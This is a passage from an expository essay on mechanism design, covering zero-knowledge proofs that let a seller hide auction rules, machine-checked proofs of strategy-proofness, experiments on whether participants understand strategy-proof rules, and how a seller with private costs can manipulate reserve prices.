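If the buyer reports 2, the price is low enough for a sale. The seller discloses the price and the exponents 4 and 5. The buyer checks that 3⁴ leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 23 and that 2⁵ leaves 9, and then pays 2.

If the buyer reports 1, there is no sale, and the seller has to prove that the price is at least 2 without saying whether it is 2 or 3. A two-bit number is at least 2 exactly when its first bit is 1. The seller therefore proves that they know an exponent that turns 3 into 12. In this small case they could just disclose the 4, which would reveal nothing about the second bit. But longer prices need a proof that keeps the exponent secret, and Canetti and colleagues build theirs from one that Schnorr published in 1991:

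1. The seller picks a random number, say 6, and sends 3⁶, which leaves 16.
2. The buyer sends back a random challenge between 1 and 11, say 2.
3. The seller answers with 6 + 2 × 4 = 14, reduced to 3. (Exponents work modulo 11 here, because 3¹¹ leaves 1.)
4. The buyer checks that 3³ equals 16 × 12². Both leave 4.

This is convincing because the seller has to send the 16 before seeing the challenge. Anyone who could answer two different challenges could work out the exponent. For example, a challenge of 3 would have required the answer 7, and (7 − 3)/(3 − 2) = 4, which is the exponent. A seller who doesn't know the exponent can therefore prepare for only one of the eleven possible challenges. The buyer learns nothing about the exponent, because anyone could produce a record that looks just as valid by picking the challenge and answer first and then calculating an opening number to fit.

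A report of 0 is harder because the seller must prove that the price is at least 1, meaning at least one of the two bits is 1, without revealing which. So the seller proves that they know an exponent that turns 3 into 12 or one that turns 3 into 9. They run two copies of Schnorr's proof and may split the buyer's challenge between the two copies as they like, as long as the shares add up to the challenge (again modulo 11).

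The seller has no exponent to base 3 for the 9, so they fake a record in advance. They choose a share of 3 and an answer of 5, then calculate that the opening number must be 8. They open with 16 for the 12, as before. If the buyer's challenge is 5, the share left for the 12 is 2, and the seller answers 3. Both copies pass, since 3³ and 16 × 12² both leave 4, and 3⁵ and 8 × 9³ both leave 13. The buyer cannot tell which copy the seller prepared in advance. A seller who knew neither exponent would have to fake both copies, and the shares would then add up to the challenge only by luck.

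| Buyer's report | What the seller does | What the buyer learns about the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | proves that at least one bit is 1 | it is at least 1 |
| 1 | proves that the first bit is 1 | it is at least 2 |
| 2 or 3 | opens both bits | it is 2 |

With numbers this small, the seller can cheat. The second number, 9, equals both 2⁵ and 3² modulo 23, so if the buyer reports 3, the seller can open the second bit as a 1 and claim that the price was 3 all along. Finding both exponents amounts to solving 2ˣ = 3 modulo 23, which gives x = 8. This is the *discrete logarithm* problem. Anyone can solve it for a modulus of 23 by listing the powers of 2. Real use needs a suitably chosen modulus hundreds of digits long, for which nobody knows a feasible way to solve the problem on an ordinary computer. The calculations for the seller and buyer still take little computing power, and Canetti and colleagues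 say that a smartwatch could do them.

The same ambiguity keeps the seller's price secret. Because 2¹⁰ also leaves a remainder of 12, the pair (12, 9) could stand for any of the four prices. The random exponents make every pair equally likely whatever the price is, so even a buyer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing about the price from the pair.

### Hidden reserves and hidden inequalities

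With several bidders, the same technique produces a second-price auction with a secret reserve. Suppose Ada bids 80 and Ben 60. If the reserve is 50, the seller proves that it is no more than 60, and Ada pays 60 without learning the reserve. If the reserve is 70, the seller opens the commitment and Ada pays 70. If the reserve is 90, the seller proves that it is above 80 and keeps the painting.

A seller can also hide the price of one item while selling another. Suppose a buyer wants only one of two items and values them at 70 and 50, and the hidden prices are 40 and 45. The buyer gets the first item for 40. The seller then proves only that the second price is at least 20, because the buyer would prefer the first item at any second price above that.

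These mechanisms are individually rational and strategy-proof whatever the hidden numbers are, so the seller has nothing to prove in advance. In the lottery with two prices, however, the buyer can safely report honestly only if the first price, s₁, is no higher than the second, s₂. The seller commits to each bit of both prices and then has to prove this inequality before the buyer reports anything.

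The proof compares the two prices bit by bit, starting from the left. The inequality s₁ ≤ s₂ holds exactly when at least one of the following is true at every position:

- the bit of s₁ is 0;
- the bit of s₂ is 1;
- at some earlier position, the bit of s₁ is 0 and the bit of s₂ is 1.

If the prices s₁ and s₂ are 1 and 2, they are 01 and 10 in binary. The first position passes because s₁ has a 0 there. The second position fails the first two tests but passes the third because s₂ has the larger bit in the first position. If the prices are swapped, the first position fails all three tests.

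Each condition is a claim to know certain exponents. Knowing an exponent to base g shows that a bit is 0, and knowing one to base h shows that it is 1. At each position, the seller splits a challenge as before to prove that at least one condition holds without revealing which. The third condition involves two bits, which the existing proofs did not cover, so Canetti and colleagues extend those proofs by using the same share of the challenge for both exponents. The buyer learns that s₁ ≤ s₂ and nothing else about the prices.

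If the buyer then reports a value high enough to get the item for certain, the seller proves what s₁ + s₂ equals without revealing either price. To do this, the seller commits to the digits carried at each step of the addition and proves that every step is correct. Any other calculation can be broken into small steps in the same way, so the method is not limited to prices. In a system that matches students to schools, for example, the designer could hide which of several well-known procedures it is using.

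The buyer still learns a hidden price when the item sells. A buyer who pays 70 can work out that the seller's cost was 40, just as if the price had been on display. Canetti and colleagues promise only that players learn no more than they would from a trustworthy mediator, who would also have to name the price. The seller can avoid this by randomising the payment. If the hidden price is 70 and values never exceed 100, the buyer can pay 100 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise. The seller proves that the draw was fair without revealing its odds. This suits only buyers who care only about the average payment, because someone who values the item at 80 will usually pay 100 for it.

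### Four requirements

Canetti and colleagues define what a protocol must achieve in terms of two numbers. B is the most computing work a cheat can do, and ε is the largest chance of success a cheat is allowed. The cheat could be the designer, who may want to break the rules, or a player, who may want to uncover them.

A protocol is *implementing* if an honest designer can use it to run any individually rational and strategy-proof mechanism within its size limits. Following the instructions must produce that mechanism's outcome and pass every check with certainty.

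It is *committing* if a designer limited to B steps of work almost never gets away with a breach. Whatever strategy the designer uses, there must be some individually rational and strategy-proof mechanism M, fixed before the reports come in, such that for all reports t,

Pr[both checks pass and the outcome is not M(t)] ≤ ε.

For mechanisms that involve chance, the outcome must also match the public random bits. If the messages pass the checks, the designer's conduct almost certainly amounts to following one such mechanism, even if the designer never wrote it down or thought about the problem in those terms.

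*Hiding* protects the designer by limiting what the messages reveal about the mechanism. Suppose a program limited to B steps tries to guess from the messages which of two individually rational and strategy-proof mechanisms the designer is using. Let p₁ be the probability that it answers "the first" when the designer is using the first, and p₂ the probability that it gives the same answer when the designer is using the second. Then |p₁ − p₂| must be at most ε for every such program and every such pair of mechanisms. After the outcome is revealed, the same must hold for any two mechanisms that would have produced that outcome from the same reports and random bits.

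Finally, a protocol is *computationally unobtrusive* if honest participants do hardly more work than they would under open rules. The extra work must grow more slowly than any positive power of B or 1/ε, so protecting against a much stronger cheater requires only a little more work from honest participants.

Publishing the mechanism meets every requirement except hiding. Saying nothing until the outcome is announced hides the mechanism but commits the designer to nothing.

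### The theorem and its assumptions

Theorem 5.1 of the paper states that, under standard assumptions about which computations are infeasible, a protocol meeting all four requirements exists for every choice of B and ε and every limit on the mechanism's length and running time. In the general construction, each proof is a single message from the designer, so the players do not have to send challenges.

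Any one of four assumptions is enough:

- the RSA assumption, which concerns a problem closely related to factoring large numbers;
- learning with errors, or LWE, the assumption that large systems of linear equations are hard to solve when the equations contain small random errors;
- the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, a relative of the discrete logarithm problem, together with learning parity with noise, which resembles LWE but uses single bits;
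- a version of the Diffie–Hellman assumption for groups with an extra operation called a bilinear pairing.

The proof shows that anyone who could break the protocol could use the same method to solve the underlying problem, and so to break into real systems that depend on that problem being hard. Nobody has proved that such problems are hard. Canetti and colleagues compare these hardness assumptions to the belief that P ≠ NP, but the assumptions are stronger, so they could be false even if P ≠ NP is true.

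Large quantum computers could calculate discrete logarithms, so sellers would need to replace the simple constructions above. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in unnamed cryptography that protects the internet. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, takes this cryptography to include 256-bit elliptic curves, a common setting for discrete logarithms, but Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, finds the public wording inconclusive. LWE looks safer for now. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that a separate quantum attack weakens some structured versions of LWE in theory, but regards the same set of results as evidence for the security of the unstructured version.

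The timing of a break also matters. In the hidden-price example, a breakthrough a year after the sale would harm nobody, because the seller can no longer change the outcome and the messages hide the price even from someone with unlimited computing power. The general theorem guarantees secrecy only against players with limited computing power, so a designer whose rules would still be sensitive in twenty years has to consider whether computers of that time could uncover them.

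### What a designer gains from secrecy

Canetti and colleagues mostly take the wish for secrecy as given. They do not model why the seller in their opening example wants to hide its cost, and in the standard model of a single sale, the seller earns the same profit whether or not the buyer knows that cost. Reasons for secrecy have to come from outside that model. For example, a rival or a supplier could use the information.

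For cases where hiding information changes the designer's payoff directly, they point to the literature on the *informed principal*, which studies designers with private information. In his 1983 paper in this field, Myerson makes explicit that the designer relies on a trusted mediator. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1990 that a designer can gain by hiding its type from the player, as long as the designer knows what the player believes about that type.

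An employer can gain by not disclosing its rules because the worker's conditions then have to hold only on average across the employer's possible types. Suppose a worker thinks that an employer is equally likely to be of type A or type B. The contract must make it worthwhile for the worker to take the job (the first condition) and to report honestly (the second). For type A, falling one unit short on the first condition raises its payoff by 3, and exceeding the second by one unit lowers its payoff by 1. For type B, the conditions are reversed. If each type falls one unit short on the condition where it gains 3 and exceeds the other by one unit, each gains 3 − 1 = 2. Both conditions still hold on average for a worker who cannot tell the types apart, although a worker who knew the type would see that one of them fails.

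The protocol can deliver this gain without a mediator, and it keeps the designer's type hidden afterwards, apart from what the outcome reveals. But neither employer's contract is both individually rational and incentive compatible on its own, so the designer cannot give the usual proof. The employer would instead have to prove the weaker claim that these conditions hold on average over its possible types, and the worker would have to accept the probabilities used in that average.

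Employers also have everyday reasons to keep contract terms secret. An employer might pay a salesperson a fixed percentage of revenue after costs, and prove in advance that the percentage is high enough to make the effort worthwhile. If sales come to 1,000 and the salesperson receives 60, the share could be 10 per cent after costs of 400 or 20 per cent after costs of 700. The salesperson can verify that the employer kept to the contract without learning the percentage or the costs, and colleagues cannot compare their percentages.

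Secrecy sometimes helps both sides. Canetti and colleagues cite Johannes Hörner and Nicolas Vieille, who found that bargainers in a market with hidden quality are more likely to agree if rejected offers stay private. They also cite a field experiment in which people were more honest when told that a mechanism was strategy-proof but not how it worked.

### What the proofs cannot do

If a check fails, everyone learns that the designer cheated, but courts or reputation must still deter cheating, as they do when the rules are public. A seller who dislikes the bids can also stop replying, or offer an unsold painting again under a new commitment unless the hidden mechanism covers later sales.

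The protocol also needs random numbers that the designer does not control. In the small example, a seller who chose g and h could pick g = 2 and then set h = 2⁸, which leaves a remainder of 3. Because the seller would know the exponent 8, they could open any committed bit as either 0 or 1, however large the modulus. Canetti and colleagues suggest several sources of public randomness, including published data that none of the parties can influence and the random numbers broadcast by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They assume such a source exists and do not model it.

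Players must also trust software, since hardly anyone will check these proofs by hand. Canetti and colleagues compare this to trusting the lock icon in a web browser, which people do because a reputable organisation wrote the program and independent experts audited it. Unlike Böttiger, the software's developers never see the secret. Each side needs to trust only its own software, so a buyer with sound software is safe whatever program the seller uses.

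A company could prove to a regulator that its hidden auction rules meet a legal requirement, but only if the requirement can be stated formally. Such a proof could be useful in disputes like the antitrust case mentioned by Canetti and colleagues, in which Google was accused of tweaking the reserve prices in its auctions. Somebody would still have to read the rules to judge whether they respect the spirit of the law.

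The proofs are also little help to a buyer who must choose between sellers. Suppose two sellers offer the same item at hidden prices of 30 and 60, and a buyer who values it at 80 can deal with only one of them. Both sellers can prove that their rules are individually rational and strategy-proof, but the buyer still can't tell which is cheaper. With published prices, the buyer could. Canetti and colleagues think cryptography could compare the hidden offers and reveal only the buyer's best choice, but they do not work out how. Until someone does, sellers competing for customers will often have good reason to show their prices.

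## Whether players can tell from the rules that honesty pays

When a seller discloses all the rules, buyers still have to work out whether honesty is safe. Many people evidently fail to, even under rules that economists proved strategy-proof decades ago.

Much of the field evidence comes from matching systems, in which people rank schools or jobs and a central procedure assigns the places. *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2015) cites a study by Hassidim and co-authors of Israel's match for graduate places in psychology. Nearly 20 per cent of applicants obviously misreported their preferences, although the mechanism gave them no reason to. In an online survey by Rees-Jones and Skowronek, 23 per cent of recent participants in the American match for medical residencies did not play the dominant strategy. In Denver and New Orleans, officials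 told parents to list schools in their true order of preference. Many parents had heard this advice, but few trusted it, and they commonly followed strategies based on mistaken ideas of how the match worked.

### 309 million inequalities

Suppose three bidders can each have any whole-dollar value from 0 to 100, which makes 101 possible values. To check that a rule is strategy-proof by brute force, one has to compare honesty with 100 possible lies, for each bidder, each true value and each pair of reports from the other two. That makes

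3 × 101 × 101² × 100 = 309,090,300

inequalities. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would finish in about a third of a second. With ten bidders, the same computer would need about three and a half million years.

Golowich and Li (2021), in *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, show that the difficulty of checking depends on how the designer writes the rules. If the rules are a table of every type's payoff from every combination of reports, the checking time grows only in proportion to the table's size, but for the three bidders above, the table would have 312 million entries. Real rules are much shorter, which makes them hard to check. When the designer writes them compactly, as a circuit of logic gates, the problem is *co-NP-complete*. A single profitable lie is a short proof that a rule is not strategy-proof, but no known method can always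 confirm quickly that a rule is strategy-proof, and most experts believe that none exists.

This result concerns the worst case, but designers tend to know why their rules work. In a second-price auction, for example, a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what they pay if they do. This short argument covers all 309 million inequalities and the ten-bidder case.

But bidders can also think they recognise this argument where it doesn't apply. In the generalised second-price auction that Google used to sell advertising, the highest bidder gets the best position on the page, the next bidder gets the second position, and each pays the bid just below their own. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks a day and the second 80. A click is worth 10 dollars to an advertiser whose two rivals bid 8 and 2. An honest bid of 10 wins the top position at 8 dollars a click, for a gain of 200. A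 bid of 7 wins the second position at 2 dollars a click, for a gain of 640. The advertiser never pays their own bid, but it determines which rival's bid they pay. According to Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Google's advertising materials appeared to imply that this auction was strategy-proof. (This is the Li who wrote *Credible Auctions* with Akbarpour.)

### Proofs that a computer can check

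Barthe and colleagues propose that the designer supply a proof that software can check. Writing such a proof takes skill, but the designer knows the mechanism well and has to write it only once. Each player then runs a checking program and doesn't need to understand the proof.

Their test case was a procedure that Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian published in 2011, which few bidders could judge by reading it. It turns any algorithm for choosing outcomes into a mechanism in which honesty is best on average over the other players' types. The procedure mixes each player's report with random types drawn from the same population. An internal auction then matches these with a second set of random types, called surrogates, and the algorithm receives the surrogate matched with the player's report instead of the report itself. Honesty is best because the internal auction is strategy-proof and because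 the surrogates follow the same distribution as real types, so replacing reports with surrogates does not change what each player should expect from the others.

To verify this, Barthe and colleagues wrote a program that computes one player's payoff, then compared a run in which the player is honest with one in which the player may report anything. If the honest payoff is always at least as high, the mechanism is incentive compatible. Automatic solvers proved all but three of the necessary steps, and the researchers proved those three by hand with other proof software. Their work included the first formal verification of incentives in the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*. This mechanism extends the second-price auction to choices among many outcomes by charging each player for the loss they impose on the others.

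Such proofs have since become much cheaper to write. Two separate projects, both called EconCSLib, now collect economic theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. In *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), human experts settle the definitions and AI tools help with the proofs. This library includes verified results on the second-price auction, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism and Myerson's optimal auction. In the other *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026), language models write all the Lean code, and they had formalised 20 research papers by July 2026. The models' work on the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost about 16,000 dollars at list prices, which a government that sells radio licences could easily afford.

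Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to read that statement and decide whether it describes the right rule. Garg found that most errors are mismatches between the formal statement and its intended meaning, such as when the code assumes something it should have proved. Garg prints a short Lean definition of a standard learning method and concedes that people unfamiliar with Lean, including Garg, cannot readily tell whether it is correct. Language models also check the translations in Garg's project, but they may repeat each other's mistakes, and people have so far checked few of the translations.

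A bidder who receives a machine-checked proof therefore has to trust whoever compared the formal rule with the catalogue, and trust that the seller's software runs the same rule. This is still a big improvement, because the definitions that someone has to read for a second-price auction would fill a few lines, however long the proof.

### Families of rules that are quick to check

The designer can also choose only from a family of rules in which checking is always quick. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (Brânzei and Procaccia, 2014) does this for the problem of where to build a facility on a street. Each resident reports a location and wants the facility as close to home as possible.

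If the town builds the facility at the average of the reported locations, a resident can sometimes gain by lying. With residents at 0, 30 and 90, the average is 40, and the resident at 30 can move the facility to their own location by reporting 0. Nobody can gain by lying if the town builds at the median, which is 30 here. The resident at 90, for example, can move the facility only by reporting a location below 30, which pushes it further away from them.

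Brânzei and Procaccia write each mechanism as a decision tree. Each branch compares two reports, and each end point places the facility at a weighted average of the reports. To look for a profitable lie, a program goes through every resident and every pair of end points. For each combination, it checks whether some set of true locations leads to the first end point while a lie by that resident leads to the second and brings the facility closer to that resident. Each check is a linear program, which computers solve quickly, so the whole search is practical as long as the tree is not too large.

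The restriction can lead to worse outcomes. The median minimises the total distance to the facility, but a tree that finds the median of many reports by comparing them in pairs is enormous. With n residents, the total distance under strategy-proof trees of manageable size can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows in proportion to n/log n. Randomising almost removes the loss, because a small tree can find the median of a random sample of residents. Still, a couple of sentences can explain to a person why the median is strategy-proof, so giving it up just to let a program check the rule doesn't seem worthwhile. The approach makes more sense for rules whose strategy-proofness has no short proof.

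### Making honesty obvious

Li looks for rules that let people easily check that honesty pays. In an ascending auction, suppose the price is 50 and Ada values the painting at 80. If she quits now, she gets nothing. If she stays in and plans to quit at 80, the worst she can do is also get nothing. Without thinking about Ben, she can see that quitting now cannot turn out better than staying.

In the sealed-bid version, she has to compare a bid of 80 with one of, say, 90. A bid of 90 might win the painting for 10, and a bid of 80 might lose. To see that the higher bid is pointless, she has to go through Ben's possible bids one at a time and notice that 90 never does better than 80 against the same bid.

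Li calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if, at every point where a player could first depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of sticking to it. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if honesty is obviously dominant for every player. Li proves that obviously dominant strategies are exactly the ones that a person can recognise as dominant without case-by-case reasoning.

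Players also need to trust the designer less when a mechanism is obviously strategy-proof. Li considers a designer who talks to each player privately and can make only promises that the player would notice being broken. Such a designer can carry out a rule and make honesty best for every player, whatever else the designer does, exactly when the rule has an obviously strategy-proof mechanism. In the ascending auction, for example, Ada's best plan is still to stay in until 80 even if the seller invents rival bidders.

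Few rules have an obviously strategy-proof mechanism. Li shows that generalised ascending auctions are the only such mechanisms for selling a single item. With three or more participants, none exists for *top trading cycles*, a well-known matching procedure. The simplicity also helps people more than computers, since Golowich and Li find that deciding whether a rule has an obviously strategy-proof mechanism is about as hard as deciding whether it is strategy-proof.

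Li tested the idea in 2015 on 144 students at Ohio State University, who played in groups of four for small amounts of money. If everybody bids honestly, the second-highest bid equals the second-highest value. In the first five rounds, the average gap between the two was $8.04 in sealed-bid second-price auctions and $3.19 in ascending auctions. In the next five rounds, the gaps were $4.99 and $1.77. Honest bidding would have earned the winner about $4 on average, which is less than the average gap in the sealed-bid auctions in both sets of rounds.

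The same pattern appeared in a game without bidding. Four players took prizes worth up to $1.25, in order of priority, and everybody knew what each prize was worth. Honest play would have led to a different outcome in 7 per cent of games when the players picked in turn, and in 36 per cent when they submitted ranked lists in advance. Nearly three in ten lists contained a mistake, although players only had to rank four sums of money by size.

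It is less clear that the ascending format itself causes the improvement. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch replicated the auction experiment with some intermediate formats. They found no significant effect from live bidding and traced almost all of the difference to the feedback bidders received. If they are right, a seller could get much of the benefit by presenting a sealed-bid auction differently.

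### Describing the same rule differently

Changing the description is the approach of Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*. Their *menu description* explains a mechanism to one player in two steps:

1. The other players' reports determine a menu of outcomes that this player could get.
2. The player gets whichever outcome on the menu their own report ranks highest.

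Strategy-proofness then takes one sentence to prove: a player's report cannot change the menu, and an honest report gets the player their favourite item on it. In a second-price auction, Ada's menu has two options, which are buying the painting at the price Ben bid and getting nothing.

The description is more useful for *deferred acceptance*, the procedure that matches American doctors to hospitals. As usually described, each applicant proposes to their favourite hospital. Each hospital provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicant so far and rejects the others, who then propose to their next choice. This description makes it hard to see why an applicant should not play safe by leaving an ambitious first choice off the list.

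To find Ada's menu, the organisers first run the procedure without her and with the hospitals proposing. Her menu consists of every hospital that would rather have her than the applicant it ended up with. Suppose Ben prefers North to South to East, and Cleo prefers North to East to South. The hospitals' priorities are:

- North: Cleo, Ada, Ben;
- South: Ada, Ben, Cleo;
- East: Cleo, Ben, Ada.

Without Ada, North proposes to Cleo and South to Ben. East proposes to Cleo and then to Ben, but both already have an offer they prefer, so East stays empty. North prefers Cleo to Ada, but South prefers Ada to Ben, and East would take anyone. Ada's menu is therefore South and East. If she honestly ranks North first and South second, she gets South. Putting North first does not hurt her, because no list she could submit would change the menu.

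Every strategy-proof mechanism has a menu description. For matching, the organisers could always find Ada's menu by rerunning the procedure once for each hospital, with a list from her that names only that hospital, and seeing which runs give her a place. But this gives little insight into how the usual procedure works. For top trading cycles, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas find a menu description that is almost the same as the usual one. They prove that deferred acceptance has no menu description so close to its usual one. The usual description keeps track of one provisional matching at a time, while any menu description that also reads applicants' lists from the top down and produces the whole matching needs almost as much bookkeeping as copying out everybody's full list.

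The usual description makes it clear that the results are consistent with each other and that no hospital place goes to two people. A menu description can obscure this, because it gives each applicant a separate explanation built on a hypothetical match. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas acknowledge that this may affect how much people trust the procedure.

### What participants understood

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tested these descriptions on 542 people, about half of them Cornell students and the rest recruited online. The mechanism was the same for everyone, but each participant received one of five explanations, with training. Participants then played ten rounds of deferred acceptance for money against three computerised players and answered 18 questions about strategy-proofness.

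| What the explanation covered | Average score on strategy-proofness (%) | Honest rankings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 54 | 48 |
| Usual description of deferred acceptance | 56 | 56 |
| Full menu description | 58 | 50 |
| Textbook-style definition of strategy-proofness | 62 | 53 |
| Short menu description, without how to find the menu | 71 | 59 |

The second row is evidence against the view that publishing the rules lets players verify their incentives. After training, 76 per cent of this group could work out a full outcome unaided and without error on their first attempt. They could have checked afterwards whether the organisers had followed the rules. But they understood that honesty was their best strategy hardly any better than people who had learned almost nothing.

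Participants who understood more played more honestly, but only above a threshold. Those who scored below about 75 per cent on the questions testing their understanding ranked the prizes honestly around half the time, while those who scored higher mostly did so 80 to 100 per cent of the time. Better teaching might not have the same effect, since people who do well on the questions may be better at such tasks in general. Compared with almost no explanation, the short menu description raised the average score by 17 points but honest rankings by only 11 points.

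The short description stated that participants' own rankings could not affect their menus but left out the calculation that would have shown why, so participants could not verify the claim. They still did better than those who received the full menu description.

### Taking someone's word for it

Other experiments suggest that a clear assurance can work better than a full account of the rules. Guillen and Hakimov (2018), in *The effectiveness of top-down advice in strategy-proof mechanisms*, used top trading cycles to assign essay topics to first-year economics students, most of whom wanted the same one. Students were told how the mechanism worked, that it was strategy-proof, or both. Describing strategy-proofness made them more honest, while describing the mechanism made them less so. Canetti and colleagues cite this field experiment in favour of secrecy. In a laboratory auction of several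 identical items, Masuda, Mikami and colleagues (2022), in *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms*, found that advice about strategy-proofness raised honest bidding from 20 to 47 per cent.

But people may follow bad advice just as readily. Brânzei and Procaccia ask in a footnote whether players would be honest if they were falsely told that a mechanism was provably truthful. An experiment summarised in *Data for: Lying through their teeth* (Guillen, 2016) tested something close to the reverse by giving participants in top trading cycles wrong advice from third parties. Over 70 per cent of participants were honest without advice, compared with under 30 per cent of those given wrong advice. Honesty also fell when participants received correct advice, whether alone or alongside wrong advice.

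High rates of honesty in such experiments don't prove that participants understood the mechanism either, since some people may be honest by default. To distinguish default honesty from understanding, *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets* (Guillen and Veszteg, 2025) uses "reverse" versions of both matching procedures, in which honesty is no longer the dominant strategy. Why people are honest may not matter to a designer who only wants to predict reports, but it should matter to the players, because someone who is honest out of habit or trust will also be honest under a rule that punishes honesty.

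Publishing the rules gives some protection even to players who will never check them. One example of a profitable lie disproves a claim of strategy-proofness, so a single sceptical bidder, competitor or journalist can expose a false claim, and everyone else can confirm the example with a short calculation. The example with bids of 10 and 7 shows that Google's auction is not strategy-proof. If the rules are secret, players need a zero-knowledge proof or a trusted insider.

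This protection works only if somebody has a reason to check the designer's claim. It also does little for a designer whose claim is true, because no single calculation can prove it. Officials in Denver and New Orleans gave parents good advice, but most parents still tried to outguess the system.

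## Whether public announcements stop an auctioneer from cheating

Bidders who understand the rules can still lose money to an auctioneer who secretly breaks them. Akbarpour and Li found that a seller has no reason to cheat in a first-price auction, but they assumed that every bidder knows the correct reserve price. In many sales, bidders know only the reserve that the seller quotes them. For example, an estate agent may phone buyers one at a time, and no buyer can find out what the agent told the others.

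*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, by Martino Banchio, Andrzej Skrzypacz and Frank Yang, studies auctions in which only the seller knows their own cost, meaning what the item is worth to them if it stays unsold. The best reserve price depends on this cost. The paper proves that no static auction (one in which each bidder acts just once), not even a first-price auction, can then be both optimal and credible.

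### A different reserve for each bidder

Suppose Ada and Ben each value an item at 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7. A seller with a cost of 0 can do no better than a reserve price of 1, while a seller with a cost of 0.7 does best with a reserve of 2.

When the reserve is 2, bidders with a value of 2 bid 2 and the others stay out. When the reserve is 1, bidders with a value of 1 bid 1, and those with a value of 2 bid 5/3. A bid of 5/3 wins three times in four and gains the bidder 1/3 each time it wins, for an average of 1/4. If the same bidder bid 1, they would win one time in four and gain 1 when they won, for the same average.

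Now suppose the seller's cost is 0. The seller quotes Ada a reserve of 1, and she bids 5/3. If the seller quotes Ben the same reserve, the sale brings in 5/3, or about 1.67, whatever Ben does. Instead, the seller tells Ben that the reserve is 2. Ben bids 2 half the time. Otherwise he stays out and Ada pays 5/3. Expected revenue rises to about 1.83.

Neither bidder can detect this. Ben thinks the seller has a high cost, and if Ada loses, she can assume that Ben also bid 5/3 and won the tie. But if Ada expects the trick, she will bid less, and the seller will earn less than in an honest auction.

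A seller can also gain by lowering the reserve after earlier bidders decline to bid. Suppose there are three bidders, the seller's cost is 0.7, and the first two have declined to bid at a reserve of 2. If the seller also quotes the third bidder 2, there is a one-half chance of gaining 1.3, for an average profit of 0.65. But the seller can pretend to have a cost of 0 and quote a reserve of 1. The third bidder, who thinks the other two are still competing, bids 13/7 (about 1.86) if their value is 2, and 1 if their value is 1. This raises the average profit to 0.73. If the third bidder knew nobody else was left, they would never bid more than 1.

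When values and costs can lie anywhere in a range, one of these tricks is almost always available. The seller gains by quoting the last bidder a higher reserve if the best bid so far is above the true reserve, and a lower one if it is below. Quoting a lower reserve also works in a Dutch auction, where the price falls until somebody accepts it. An optimal Dutch auction may therefore no longer be credible when the seller's cost is private.

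### What a seller can do without an announcement

In the two-value example, the seller could avoid the problem by setting a reserve of 2 regardless of its own cost. A low-cost seller would expect 1.5 from this, the same as from an honest reserve of 1. But with more possible values, the best reserve changes with the cost, and a seller who ignores this earns less on average.

Banchio and colleagues show that a static auction that treats all bidders alike and charges only the winner remains credible only if it is a first-price auction whose permitted bids do not depend on the seller's cost. Suppose instead that high-cost sellers allowed a top bid of 2 and low-cost sellers a top bid of 5/3. A low-cost seller who had already received a bid of 5/3 would then show the last bidder the high-cost menu of bids. The top bids must therefore match, and the same argument applies to how often bidders choose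 the top bid, then to each lower bid in turn. The seller's cost can affect the result only at the end, when the seller may refuse a winning bid that does not cover it. This is equivalent to a secret reserve price, which many real auctions have.

The loss from this restriction can be small. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the seller's cost is 0 or 50 with equal probability. A fixed reserve of 62.5 earns an average profit of 24.6. Also allowing bids of exactly 50, which the seller rejects when its cost is 50, raises the average profit to 26.3. A seller who could commit to the best reserve for each cost would earn about 26.6, so in this example a fairly odd set of allowed bids recovers most of what the seller loses by being unable to commit.

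### Announcing the reserve, or only the deadline

If the seller publicly announces the reserve before hearing from anyone, neither trick works. If Ben has heard the seller tell everyone that the reserve is 1, he will notice if the seller quotes him 2. The first-price auction with the best reserve for the seller's cost is then credible again. The announcement doesn't have to be truthful about the cost, because the seller hasn't learned anything about the bids yet and has no reason to announce the wrong reserve.

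Announcing when bids will be accepted can be enough to stop an auctioneer from cheating. Some house sellers, for example, say publicly that they will accept bids only at noon on Sunday. They can still quote the reserve to each buyer in private, but if all the bids arrive at once, they cannot adjust one buyer's reserve in response to another's bid. The announcement need not include prices, provided it prevents the seller from learning one bid before asking for another.

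Banchio and colleagues give several reasons why sellers might not make such announcements. A seller may want to keep the sale secret and approach only a few buyers, and some buyers may not want others to know they took part. The seller may also be the only one who knows when the item will become available, which makes a common deadline hard to arrange.

### A secret deal before the announcement

The seller can also strike a deal with one bidder before making the announcement. Suppose the seller in the two-value example has a cost of 0 and privately offers Ada a choice:

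- If she bids 1, the seller will announce a reserve of 1 and run the usual auction.
- If she bids 1.48, the seller will announce a reserve of 2. If Ben meets it, he gets the item. Otherwise, the seller will quietly sell it to Ada for 1.48.

If Ada's value is 2, the honest auction gives her an average gain of at most 0.25. The deal gives her a one-half chance of gaining 0.52, for an average of 0.26. The seller's expected revenue from her in this case rises from 1.67 to 1.74. If Ada's value is 1, she chooses the first option and nothing changes. Any secret price between 1.33 and 1.50 would make both Ada and the seller better off.

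The gain comes at Ben's expense. He hears a public reserve of 2 and doesn't know that the seller chose it after learning Ada's value. If he understood the arrangement, he would realise that an announced reserve of 1 meant Ada's value was 1, and would then bid 1 instead of 5/3. The seller would lose more from this than the deal brings in.

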